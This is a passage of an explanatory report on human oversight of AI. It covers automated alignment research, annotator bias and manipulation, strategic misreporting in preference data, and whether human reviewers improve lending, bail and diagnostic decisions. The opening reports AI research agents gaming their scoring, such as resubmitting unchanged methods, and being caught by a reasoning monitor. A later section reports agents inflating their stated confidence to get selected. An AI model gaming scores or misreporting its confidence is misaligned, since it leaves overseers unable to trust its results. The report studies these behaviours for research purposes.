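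The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals.

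Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. A fairer test of human guidance compared 30 new runs that started with a human idea to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results.

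People decided which faults to work on, selected and validated the benchmarks, kept one benchmark hidden and set the limits on computing time. They also barred methods that damaged the model's general abilities, copied answers from a stronger model or trained on the test questions. Agents broke or tried to get around the rules in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), for example by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 detected these attempts, and the researchers excluded the runs. Anthropic believes that the monitor caught most of the cheating because this model tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but cautions that future models may not.

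In an earlier Anthropic experiment, automated researchers looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Their best method recovered 97% of the advantage that correct labels would have given, at a cost of about $18,000. Calculating that score also required correct labels for comparison.

Success is harder to define for other kinds of safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents could look convincing yet contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive. Chen and colleagues chose faults with existing benchmarks partly to avoid this danger. When a fault is too rare or too new to have a benchmark, someone has to judge the research itself, and if they miss a mistake, they will accept a flawed solution.

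## When the people who label and correct the data distort it

Human corrections improve a system only if they are right. Annotators can mislabel a loan file by accident, out of shared prejudice, or on purpose, and each problem needs a different remedy.

### Error, shared bias and manipulation

Annotators make honest errors, such as misreading a date. Different people tend to make these errors on different files, so extra labels for each file cancel many of them out. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of files independently, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%.

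Voting doesn't help if all three annotators believe that seasonal workers are unreliable. They will mislabel the same farmers, and so will anyone else the bank hires who shares that belief. To find a shared bias, the bank needs annotators with a different outlook, or evidence that doesn't depend on annotators' opinions, such as repayment records.

A person manipulates the data when they know the right label but enter another, perhaps to help a friend, meet a target or steer the system. Extra annotators help if they are honest, but a manipulator can adapt to the checks, for instance by correctly labelling files that look like tests. The bank has to remove the motive or the opportunity, and keep records of who did what.

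Inconsistent but honest decisions can be useful when the data include outcomes. When loan officers who usually reject farmers occasionally approve one, those approvals produce evidence that farmers repay. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, models an algorithm that learns from people's past decisions, with CV screening as the main application. In the model, the algorithm can remove people's bias only if their decisions were inconsistent enough. Otherwise it repeats or worsens the bias.

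### How 50 labels disappear among 10,000

Suppose 500 of the bank's 10,000 training labels are for seasonal farmers, and someone changes 50 of them from "repaid" to "defaulted". This alters 0.5% of all the labels but 10% of the farmers' labels. If those 50 farmers all live in one valley, the tool can learn to refuse farmers from that valley.

The bank then tests the tool on 2,000 new files, including 100 from farmers, 10 of whom farm in the valley. The tool gets those 10 wrong, and its accuracy falls from 92% to 91.5%. The margin of error for a test of this size is about ±1.2 percentage points, so the developers would probably attribute the fall to chance. Separate results for farmers would show a drop of 10 percentage points.

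Even that check fails if the same people distort the test labels in the same way. The tool's refusals in the valley then match those labels, so it scores 92%. A tool trained on honestly labeled files would score 91.5% and look slightly worse.

### Exam marks and poverty scores

In two well-documented cases, neither involving AI, people manipulated records near a cut-off, where a small change can alter what happens to a person.

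New York's high-school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, are scored from 0 to 100, with pass marks at 55 and 65. For years, teachers marked exams from their own schools. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) found that the number of pupils receiving each score jumped sharply at the pass marks. They estimated that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would have fallen just short of a pass mark, or about 6% of all tests taken.

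As safeguards, two teachers independently graded each essay, and maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64 had to be scored again, with different teachers rating the open questions. But re-scoring also gave schools another chance to find the missing points. Manipulation fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring exams that fell just below the pass marks. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools marked the exams at a few central sites.

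Dee and colleagues found little sign that bonuses or school rankings explained the inflation. They think many teachers wanted to save pupils from failing. An inflated score made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take the courses and exams for an advanced diploma, perhaps because pupils moved on without mastering the basics. A marking program trained on these exams might have learned to inflate scores as well as to apply the teachers' standards.

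In Colombia, officials used a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who could receive subsidised health insurance and other help. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or less. Interviewers took a questionnaire door to door, and a computer program from the central government calculated the score from the answers. The government explained the formula to municipal officials in the second half of 1997. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) reports that from 1998 a suspiciously high number of people scored just under the cut-off compared with just above it.

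In an earlier version of the study, which covered about 18 million people, Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched, so people had generally changed the answers rather than overwritten the final score. The researchers then looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical, and flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of people in a national household survey. One municipality had recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person.

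These patterns do not prove who changed each answer, and some families did lie to interviewers. But the jump at 47 was larger where elections for mayor were closer, which suggests that local politicians were trading benefits for votes. The case also shows a drawback of transparency, because officials who know a formula can check its results but can also choose answers that produce the score they want.

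### Annotators who hand in AI output

Some annotators who are paid for their own judgement use a chatbot to do the work. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers paid to summarise research abstracts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, had used AI. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a program that recognises AI text. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at about 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut AI use by about half.

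More recent figures vary with where researchers recruit participants. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in summer 2025. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, another site for paid online studies, of using AI, but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. The participants were answering a survey rather than labelling data, and the researchers could not confirm the suspected AI use. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the answers worse.

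*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Of those 44, 57% excluded such answers from their data, and 14% kept at least some without treating them differently. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, though nobody had asked them not to.

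Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI while rating or improving ChatGPT's answers. One told Cox that they felt no joy in the work and "just needed a little boost". Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said it forbids the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

These annotators break the rules deliberately, but most probably want to save time rather than change the model. The effect on the data resembles shared bias, because thousands of people who consult the same few chatbots will repeat the same mistakes. Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and wanted to do damage. The contractor sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose and sometimes chose at random, but doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating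 too. This is one anonymous account, and nobody knows how common such sabotage is.

Honest annotators can also adopt an AI system's judgments. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 people to label quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy or street violence. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without AI, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, an open model from Meta. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but most groups that saw them felt more confident. People often accepted the suggested labels, which significantly changed the overall mix of labels.

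The AI models scored significantly higher when the researchers tested them against the assisted labels than against labels from people working alone. The suggestions might have pointed people to themes they would otherwise have missed, and many of the quotations had no single right answer. But a developer who tests a model against labels made with its suggestions is partly measuring the model's influence on the annotators.

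### Exaggerating to steer a model

Annotators who care how a chatbot behaves may also exaggerate their preferences. Suppose a bank asks three annotators how formal its letters should be, from 0 to 10, and uses the average. Two want 4 and the third wants 7, so honest answers give 5. If the third annotator answers 10, the average rises to 6, closer to the 7 that annotator wants. Exaggerating wouldn't help if the bank used the median (the middle answer), because the result would be 4 whether the third annotator answered 7 or 10.

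Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare answers rather than pick a number, which makes the problem harder. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this setting, assuming that each annotator wants the finished model to suit them, while the developer wants the highest average satisfaction across all annotators. It proves that a single annotator who answers strategically can, in the worst case, make one existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model.

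A method is strategy-proof if no annotator can ever get a better result by misreporting. But with *k* annotators, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, which would be 2.5% for a group of 40 contractors like the one OpenAI used in 2022. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategy-proof rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can leave nearly everyone unhappy.

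Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategy-proof. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of the output, and chooses the model that does best under pessimistic assumptions about what remains uncertain. Under extra assumptions about which behaviours the developer can choose from, the limit on what an annotator could gain by lying falls as that annotator makes more comparisons, roughly halving each time the number of comparisons quadruples. The model also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow.

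These proofs show what annotators could do, but they don't show how often annotators try it. Their conclusions also depend on the set-up. *The Alignment Game* (2025) describes a model in which two parties repeatedly select the outputs used for further training, and proves that neither can gain by misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that annotators act strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers, much as Colombian officials did once they knew the formula. A contractor rating a few hundred answers for an hourly wage may neither know the method nor care about the result, but an organised group of users who flood a chatbot with ratings might do both.

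Developers could also pay for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions payment schemes that can make it worthwhile to answer honestly even when nobody knows the right answer. In one such scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, people answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. A small bonus also would not sway someone who cares mainly about the model.

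Some annotators have no preference that they could exaggerate or hide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that answers to difficult questions about values often reflect no real preference, because people will choose something when asked. Taking a median or paying annotators cannot recover an opinion they never had. Developers would first have to find out which answers are stable, for instance by asking the same question again in different words.

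### Experts who caught the manipulation

People with expert knowledge can also protect a system from manipulation by outsiders. Patent examiners have to search for "prior art", earlier inventions that might show that the invention in an application is not new. US law lets applicants invent hyphenated words and give existing words new meanings, so an applicant can describe an old idea in unfamiliar language. A search tool that looks for similar wording may then miss the earlier invention.

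Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) studied this problem in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, using observational data and an experiment. The machine-learning tool favoured earlier patents whose text resembled the application, and people needed knowledge of the field to find the most relevant ones. According to SciTechDaily's *Machine Learning Has a Huge Flaw* (2020), the researchers thought it practically impossible to train the tool against every trick, because applicants can keep changing how they write.

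The study is good evidence against the idea that removing people always makes a system harder to corrupt. But the experts had no reason to want a particular application to succeed, whereas the New York teachers knew the pupils they were marking. Today's language models are also much better than the technology of 2020 at recognising an old idea in new words, although applicants can use the same models to test their wording.

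### What each defence can catch

In independent double labelling, two annotators label the same files without seeing each other's answers. The bank then has to decide how much agreement is enough. Two people who say yes to most files will often agree by luck, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

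Suppose two annotators decide whether each applicant's income is stable. Each says yes to 80% of the files, and they agree on 85%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of files and no to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.53, which means the annotators achieve about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

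A low kappa can be a sign of carelessness or unclear instructions, but labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. Suppose the annotators labelled 1,000 files and disagreed on 150, including 30 from farmers whose incomes are stable. (One annotator said yes to half of these 30, and the other said yes to the other half.) The bank then tells both annotators to treat seasonal income as unstable, and they now agree on all 30, wrongly. If nothing else changes, agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.64, although the labels have become worse. Two annotators who paste in answers from the same chatbot would also agree almost perfectly.

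Using different people for the training and test data prevents one group from both distorting the labels and confirming the distortion. Score inflation in New York ended after teachers from other schools took over the marking, which supports this kind of separation. Separation protects against shared bias only if the two groups think differently. If both come from the same branch of the bank, they may make the same assumptions about farmers.

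The bank can check annotators by hiding known-answer items, which are files whose correct labels it has already established, among the rest. These work well against annotators who guess, but less well against those who falsify only certain labels. If 50 of an annotator's 1,000 files are known-answer items and 5% of all files come from farmers, only two or three of the items will concern farmers. An annotator who falsifies one in ten farmers' labels will probably label all of those items correctly. The bank could include more farmers' files among the known-answer items, but it would have to suspect the problem first.

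AI weakens this defence further. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators failed about 12% of the questions that checked their understanding, with no significant difference between those who saw AI suggestions and those who did not. The checks used questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so they could not detect whether answers to contested questions had shifted. Xu and Malkin note that chatbots also pass the usual attention checks, arguably better than people do. They recommend recording keystrokes and pasted text to show how each answer was entered, though this means monitoring workers closely.

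A change log records who altered a label, when, and what the label was before. It would show that one person made all 50 changes to the farmers' labels. In Colombia, researchers used the stored answers, dates and names of supervisors to trace the manipulation years later. But a log doesn't show whether a change was a correction or a falsification, and it contains no sign of trouble if the annotator entered the wrong label in the first place. Someone also has to read the log. The reforms in New York followed a statistical analysis by outside researchers and a report in the Wall Street Journal, according to *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016).

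### What automation would remove

Replacing the bank's annotators with an AI system would remove their individual motives, such as favoring friends among the applicants, and much of their inconsistency, including any caused by boredom. But people would still choose the AI model, write its instructions and supply the files, and could distort the labels at that stage. After Colombia automated the calculation of its poverty scores, people manipulated the questionnaire instead.

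Automated labels may also share a bias that is harder to notice. Running the same AI model again would not expose it. A second model might help, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may share the bias. To check the labels, the bank would still need repayment records or people who know how farmers earn their living.

AI systems can also misreport strategically. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers asked AI agents how confident they were in their answers, with the evidence held fixed. When the system selected the most confident agents and rewarded them only for being selected, agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 22 percentage points, and 96% of eligible agents crossed the cut-off. Adding a reward for accurate confidence, based on the Brier score, cut the increase to 7 points, but 52% still crossed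 the cut-off. A bank that let several AI agents label its files and kept the most confident answer would therefore have to design its rules as carefully as it would for people.

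## Whether human review makes decisions more accurate

A loan tool will make some mistakes even if it is trained on accurate labels and carefully tested. A bank might ask an officer to check each decision before it takes effect. But the officer can also overturn correct decisions, so review may add more mistakes than it removes.

### How good a reviewer has to be

When a decision has only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

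*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the tool makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. An officer who catches 40% of the 50 errors leaves 30. If the same officer overturns 3% of the 950 right decisions, that adds 28 or 29 new errors. The total is 58 or 59, compared with 50 without review. This officer is about 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, but right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

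The table shows what happens if the officer stays the same and the tool changes.

| Tool's error rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review | Share of right answers the officer can overturn before review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 144 | 10% |
| 10% | 100 | 87 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 50 | 58 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 36 | 0.4% |

An officer who prevents 56 errors when the tool is poor causes 26 when it is very good, with no loss of skill. In practice, the officer might also catch a smaller share of a better tool's errors, because those that remain may be harder to spot. Someone who overrides the tool at random overturns right and wrong answers at the same rate, and so reduces accuracy whenever the tool is right more than half the time.

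The formula treats all errors alike, so it ignores the difference between losses to the bank and harm to refused applicants.

### Averages from hundreds of experiments

Researchers compare a person working with AI against two baselines. The pair shows augmentation if it outperforms the person alone, and synergy if it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. A bank legally required to use an officer may only need to know whether there is augmentation. If the bank is free to let the AI decide, it needs to know whether there is synergy, but many studies, including the Swedish mammography trial, can't show this because they included no test of the AI alone.

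Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Some measured accuracy and others speed or quality, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores (a measure of how widely they vary), with a slight correction for small samples. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 marks.

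People working with AI did better than people working alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, performed better alone, with an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the outcomes the experimenters measured, using only the stronger performer would have been better on average.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, working together beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people only 55%, and people with AI 69%. Vaccaro and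 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers add most where AI is weak, and many of the gains measured in 2020–2023 may disappear as AI overtakes people on more tasks.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis*. They drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. As of October 2026, people working with AI had an advantage of 0.53 over people alone, but a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of people alone and AI alone. The first figure is based on 1,955 measured effects, but the second on only 171, from 54 experiments. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

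Synergy is a demanding standard because the human and AI together must beat whichever of them scored higher alone in the same experiment. An institution may not know in advance whether its staff or its machine is better. When the two are close, luck partly determines which scores higher, so the baseline looks slightly better than it is. This bias could explain a small shortfall, but probably not one of half a standard deviation where the AI is stronger.

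How people and AI share the work may matter more than whether they share it. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its answer. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation and more synergy than the others. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, since those studies may have differed in other ways and the researchers tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests.

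The 2026 figures also depend on an unusual method, in which AI agents followed citations to collect 15,495 records, rejected most of them based on their abstracts, read the remaining papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Another agent, built on a different company's model, checked its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But finding no mistakes in 30 papers doesn't rule out an error rate of up to about 10%, and two AI models may misread the same paper in the same way. The analysis also leaves out unpublished work, and the smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

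### Bail judges and risk scores

Courts provide evidence about professionals making real decisions. In many American courts, a judge sees a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. The judge can follow or override the recommendation that comes with the score.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city where the law lets them consider only those risks. It compares each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with those it scored as safest. The shares have to match because a lenient judge releases more people and so sees more misconduct. Any remaining difference reflects how well the judge and the algorithm tell risky defendants from safe ones.

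The comparison is difficult because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. This is called the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues addressed it by using the court's roughly random assignment of cases, which gave each judge similar defendants. Suppose (the figures are invented) that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants with low scores see misconduct in 12%, 13% and 14% of those released, respectively. Extending this trend suggests that a judge who released all of them would see about 15%, which is the estimate for an algorithm that releases everyone with a low score. The researchers repeated the calculation for many cut-offs, to match each judge's release rate, and got similar results when they fitted the trend in other ways.

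The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random.

A court would have difficulty identifying that 10% of judges in advance. They were about as experienced as the other judges, had similar politics, and overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges put too much weight on things that predict little, such as an address in another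 state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These results partly support the argument that people know things missing from the file. Some judges had useful extra knowledge, but most judges would have made better decisions without their extra knowledge. A court could follow Meehl's advice and record how each judge's overrides turn out, then let only the judges whose overrides succeed depart from the score. Judges might object to losing their discretion because of a statistical estimate.

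A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to the judge. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), analysed 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, with its recommendation, in a randomly chosen half of the cases, and released each person on a signature or required cash bail. The researchers counted a decision as an error if the judge released someone who then committed a new crime, or required cash bail from someone who would not have committed one.

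Nobody can directly observe the second kind of error, imposing bail unnecessarily, but randomisation lets the researchers compare the two halves. The share of people who would stay out of trouble if released should be the same in both. If the judge releases more of those people when the score is available, the judge imposes unnecessary bail on fewer. The researchers can therefore calculate how much the score changes the number of errors, but not the number itself.

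The judge agreed with the score's recommendation about 6 percentage points more often when shown it, but was wrong about as often as without it. The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the highest and lowest possible differences between the score's decisions and the judge's. Even so, they found that the score alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. They concluded that the judge was the better choice if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. Llama 3, an open language model that is now well behind the leading ones, was also harsher than the judge. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

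The two studies measure different things, so their apparently contradictory findings can both be correct. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as the county used it, including the cut-off above which the algorithm recommends cash bail. A score that ranks people well will still produce many unnecessary bail orders if the cut-off is too low. In that case, the county could raise the cut-off without changing the score, and the judge's advantage might disappear.

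Both scores are also simple points systems, and a better algorithm would be harder to beat. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a simulation in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more complex model on past bail decisions. They estimated that following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their usual reasoning without their inconsistency.

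### When the machine starts to fail

Supporters of review might reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure, because reviewers are there to catch malfunctions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had scripted the advice. They told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but made it right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

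As the system became less accurate, the participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

In the first block, participants were 81% accurate, while the advice alone was 90% accurate. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the system's correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught. Even a reviewer who catches every error will be less accurate than this system alone if they reject more than about 11% of its correct answers.

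In the later blocks, participants did better than the failing system but worse than people working without it. Schlicker and colleagues point out that whether oversight succeeds therefore depends on the standard used. A hospital that compared its doctors only with the failing system would conclude that they were protecting patients, even though the patients would have been safer if the doctors had switched it off.

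The experiment exaggerates some features of a real breakdown. Few systems fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and doctors normally know more about a patient than one recording. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a clue that something was wrong, so the advice may not have been the only thing that confused participants. But such obvious signs of failure should have made the task easier, and a real doctor would also have other patients waiting.

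### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One proposed remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This should force them to examine the evidence and keep them from starting with the machine's answer and adjusting it too little. Half of Schlicker and colleagues' participants worked this way, and it did not help. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but they then changed many right answers to match bad advice. In the last block, their final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but the result does not support the remedy.

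Participants became less confident in their first answers as the system got worse, even though those answers were as good as before. The researchers tentatively suggest that people who had heard the system was 96% accurate blamed themselves when they disagreed with it.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found the same pattern among members of the public. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability that the defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave the wrong answer in the third case. Among people who judged that case before seeing the AI's answer, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. The first group then saw the AI's answer and could confirm or change their own. At this step, 43% of them were right,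 not significantly more than the 34% in the other group.

When people could confirm or change the AI's wrong answer, only 25 of the 150 endorsed it, while 58 gave the right answer and 67 chose "medium". The bad advice mostly made people unsure. A measure of automation bias that counts only full agreement would miss this effect.

The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. About 30% of each group gave the right answer in all three cases where the AI was wrong. Agudo and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments, on bail and on choosing healthier ingredients for a meal, in which people who judged first did better. Whether judging first helps is still unsettled, but the first judgement seems to be the valuable part, and people often make it worse when they can revise it.

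An institution could record the reviewer's first judgement and not let them change it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people decide, the AI gives a second opinion and a third party settles the disagreements. Suppose a loan tool errs on 5% of 1,000 files and an officer working alone errs independently on 10%. They will disagree on 140 files and make the same mistake on 5. If another officer settles the 140 and gets 10% of them wrong, those 14 mistakes and the 5 shared ones make 19 in total, compared with 50 for the tool alone.

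That is a large improvement, but it depends on the second officer, who settles the disagreements. The tool is right on 95 of the 140 disputed files, so the second officer has to be right on more than 68% of them to beat it, and disputed files are likely to be the difficult ones. Shared mistakes and the cost of reading every file would also reduce the gain, as they would with a majority vote of three officers.

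### Why laboratory and field results differ

Algorithms sometimes seem to barely affect the decisions professionals make at work. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

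The data rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment shows that an arbitrary choice between two models had little influence on admissions at a university that presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them while allowing for some imprecision. Nor does the experiment show that the officers chose well, because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit.

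Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend, and Agudo and colleagues report that they disagree with it in only 3.2% of cases. Only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. In the laboratory, about one person in six endorsed the AI's wrong answer. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 3.2%, which covers all cases and not just those in which the AI was wrong. Still, the difference suggests that a short experiment may not predict how officials treat a system they use every day.

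One reason for the difference is that participants in most experiments see only the short list of relevant facts given to the algorithm, while judges have more information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges also read police reports and victims' statements and see the defendant in person. This gives them a chance to learn something the algorithm does not know, but also many more chances to be distracted. An experiment without this extra information cannot reproduce the skill that Angelova and colleagues found in the best judges or the mistakes they found in the rest.

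People also get different feedback in experiments than in court. In one well-known experiment, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial algorithm, but they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. A judge may wait months to find out whether a prediction was right, and never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

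Experimenters make the AI system fail often, because otherwise they would have few errors to study. Agudo and colleagues' system was wrong in a third of cases. An officer whose system is wrong in one file in a hundred has much less reason to stay alert, and may lose skill over the years. Laboratory results may therefore overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch at work.

People in an experiment usually have one task, to predict correctly, but officials may have other aims, such as punishment in sentencing or a balanced intake in admissions. An override that looks bad may therefore have been made for a different reason. Angelova and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a court where the law allows only one aim, but few institutions are so restricted.

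A bank therefore cannot take the values of *c* and *w* for its own officers from someone else's experiment. It could copy the Wisconsin trial and hide the tool's recommendation in a random half of its files, which would show whether the tool improves the officers' decisions. To find out whether the officers improve on the tool's decisions, it would have to let the tool decide a random set of files alone and compare how the loans turned out. The selective labels problem would remain for the applicants it refused.

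## Whether human review makes decisions fairer

Human review can make lending more accurate but less fair if loan officers correct an AI tool's mistakes more readily for some applicants than for others. It can also make lending fairer if officers notice that the tool treats one group too harshly. To find out which happens, researchers have to choose a measure of fairness, and different measures can give different results.

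### Measures of disparity

The simplest measure compares how often each group receives a given decision. Demographic parity holds when the rates are equal, for example when a bank approves the same share of men and women. Researchers report unequal rates as a gap in percentage points or a ratio. Guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treat a ratio below 80% as unacceptable, though Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, consider this "80% rule" only a rule of thumb.

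A gap in rates between groups does not prove unfair treatment, because the groups may differ in ways that matter to the decision. Conditional demographic parity therefore compares only people who are alike in chosen respects, such as qualifications. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, measure how much decisions would differ between two people who were identical except for their group. Other researchers compare error rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants in each group whom a bank refuses.

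Whether a tool seems fair can depend on the measure used. Suppose a tool refuses 25% of one group and 40% of another, a gap of 15 percentage points. The approval rates are 75% and 60%, and 60 is exactly 80% of 75, so the tool just meets the 80% rule. Yet members of the second group are 1.6 times as likely to be refused.

### Overrides can widen or narrow a gap

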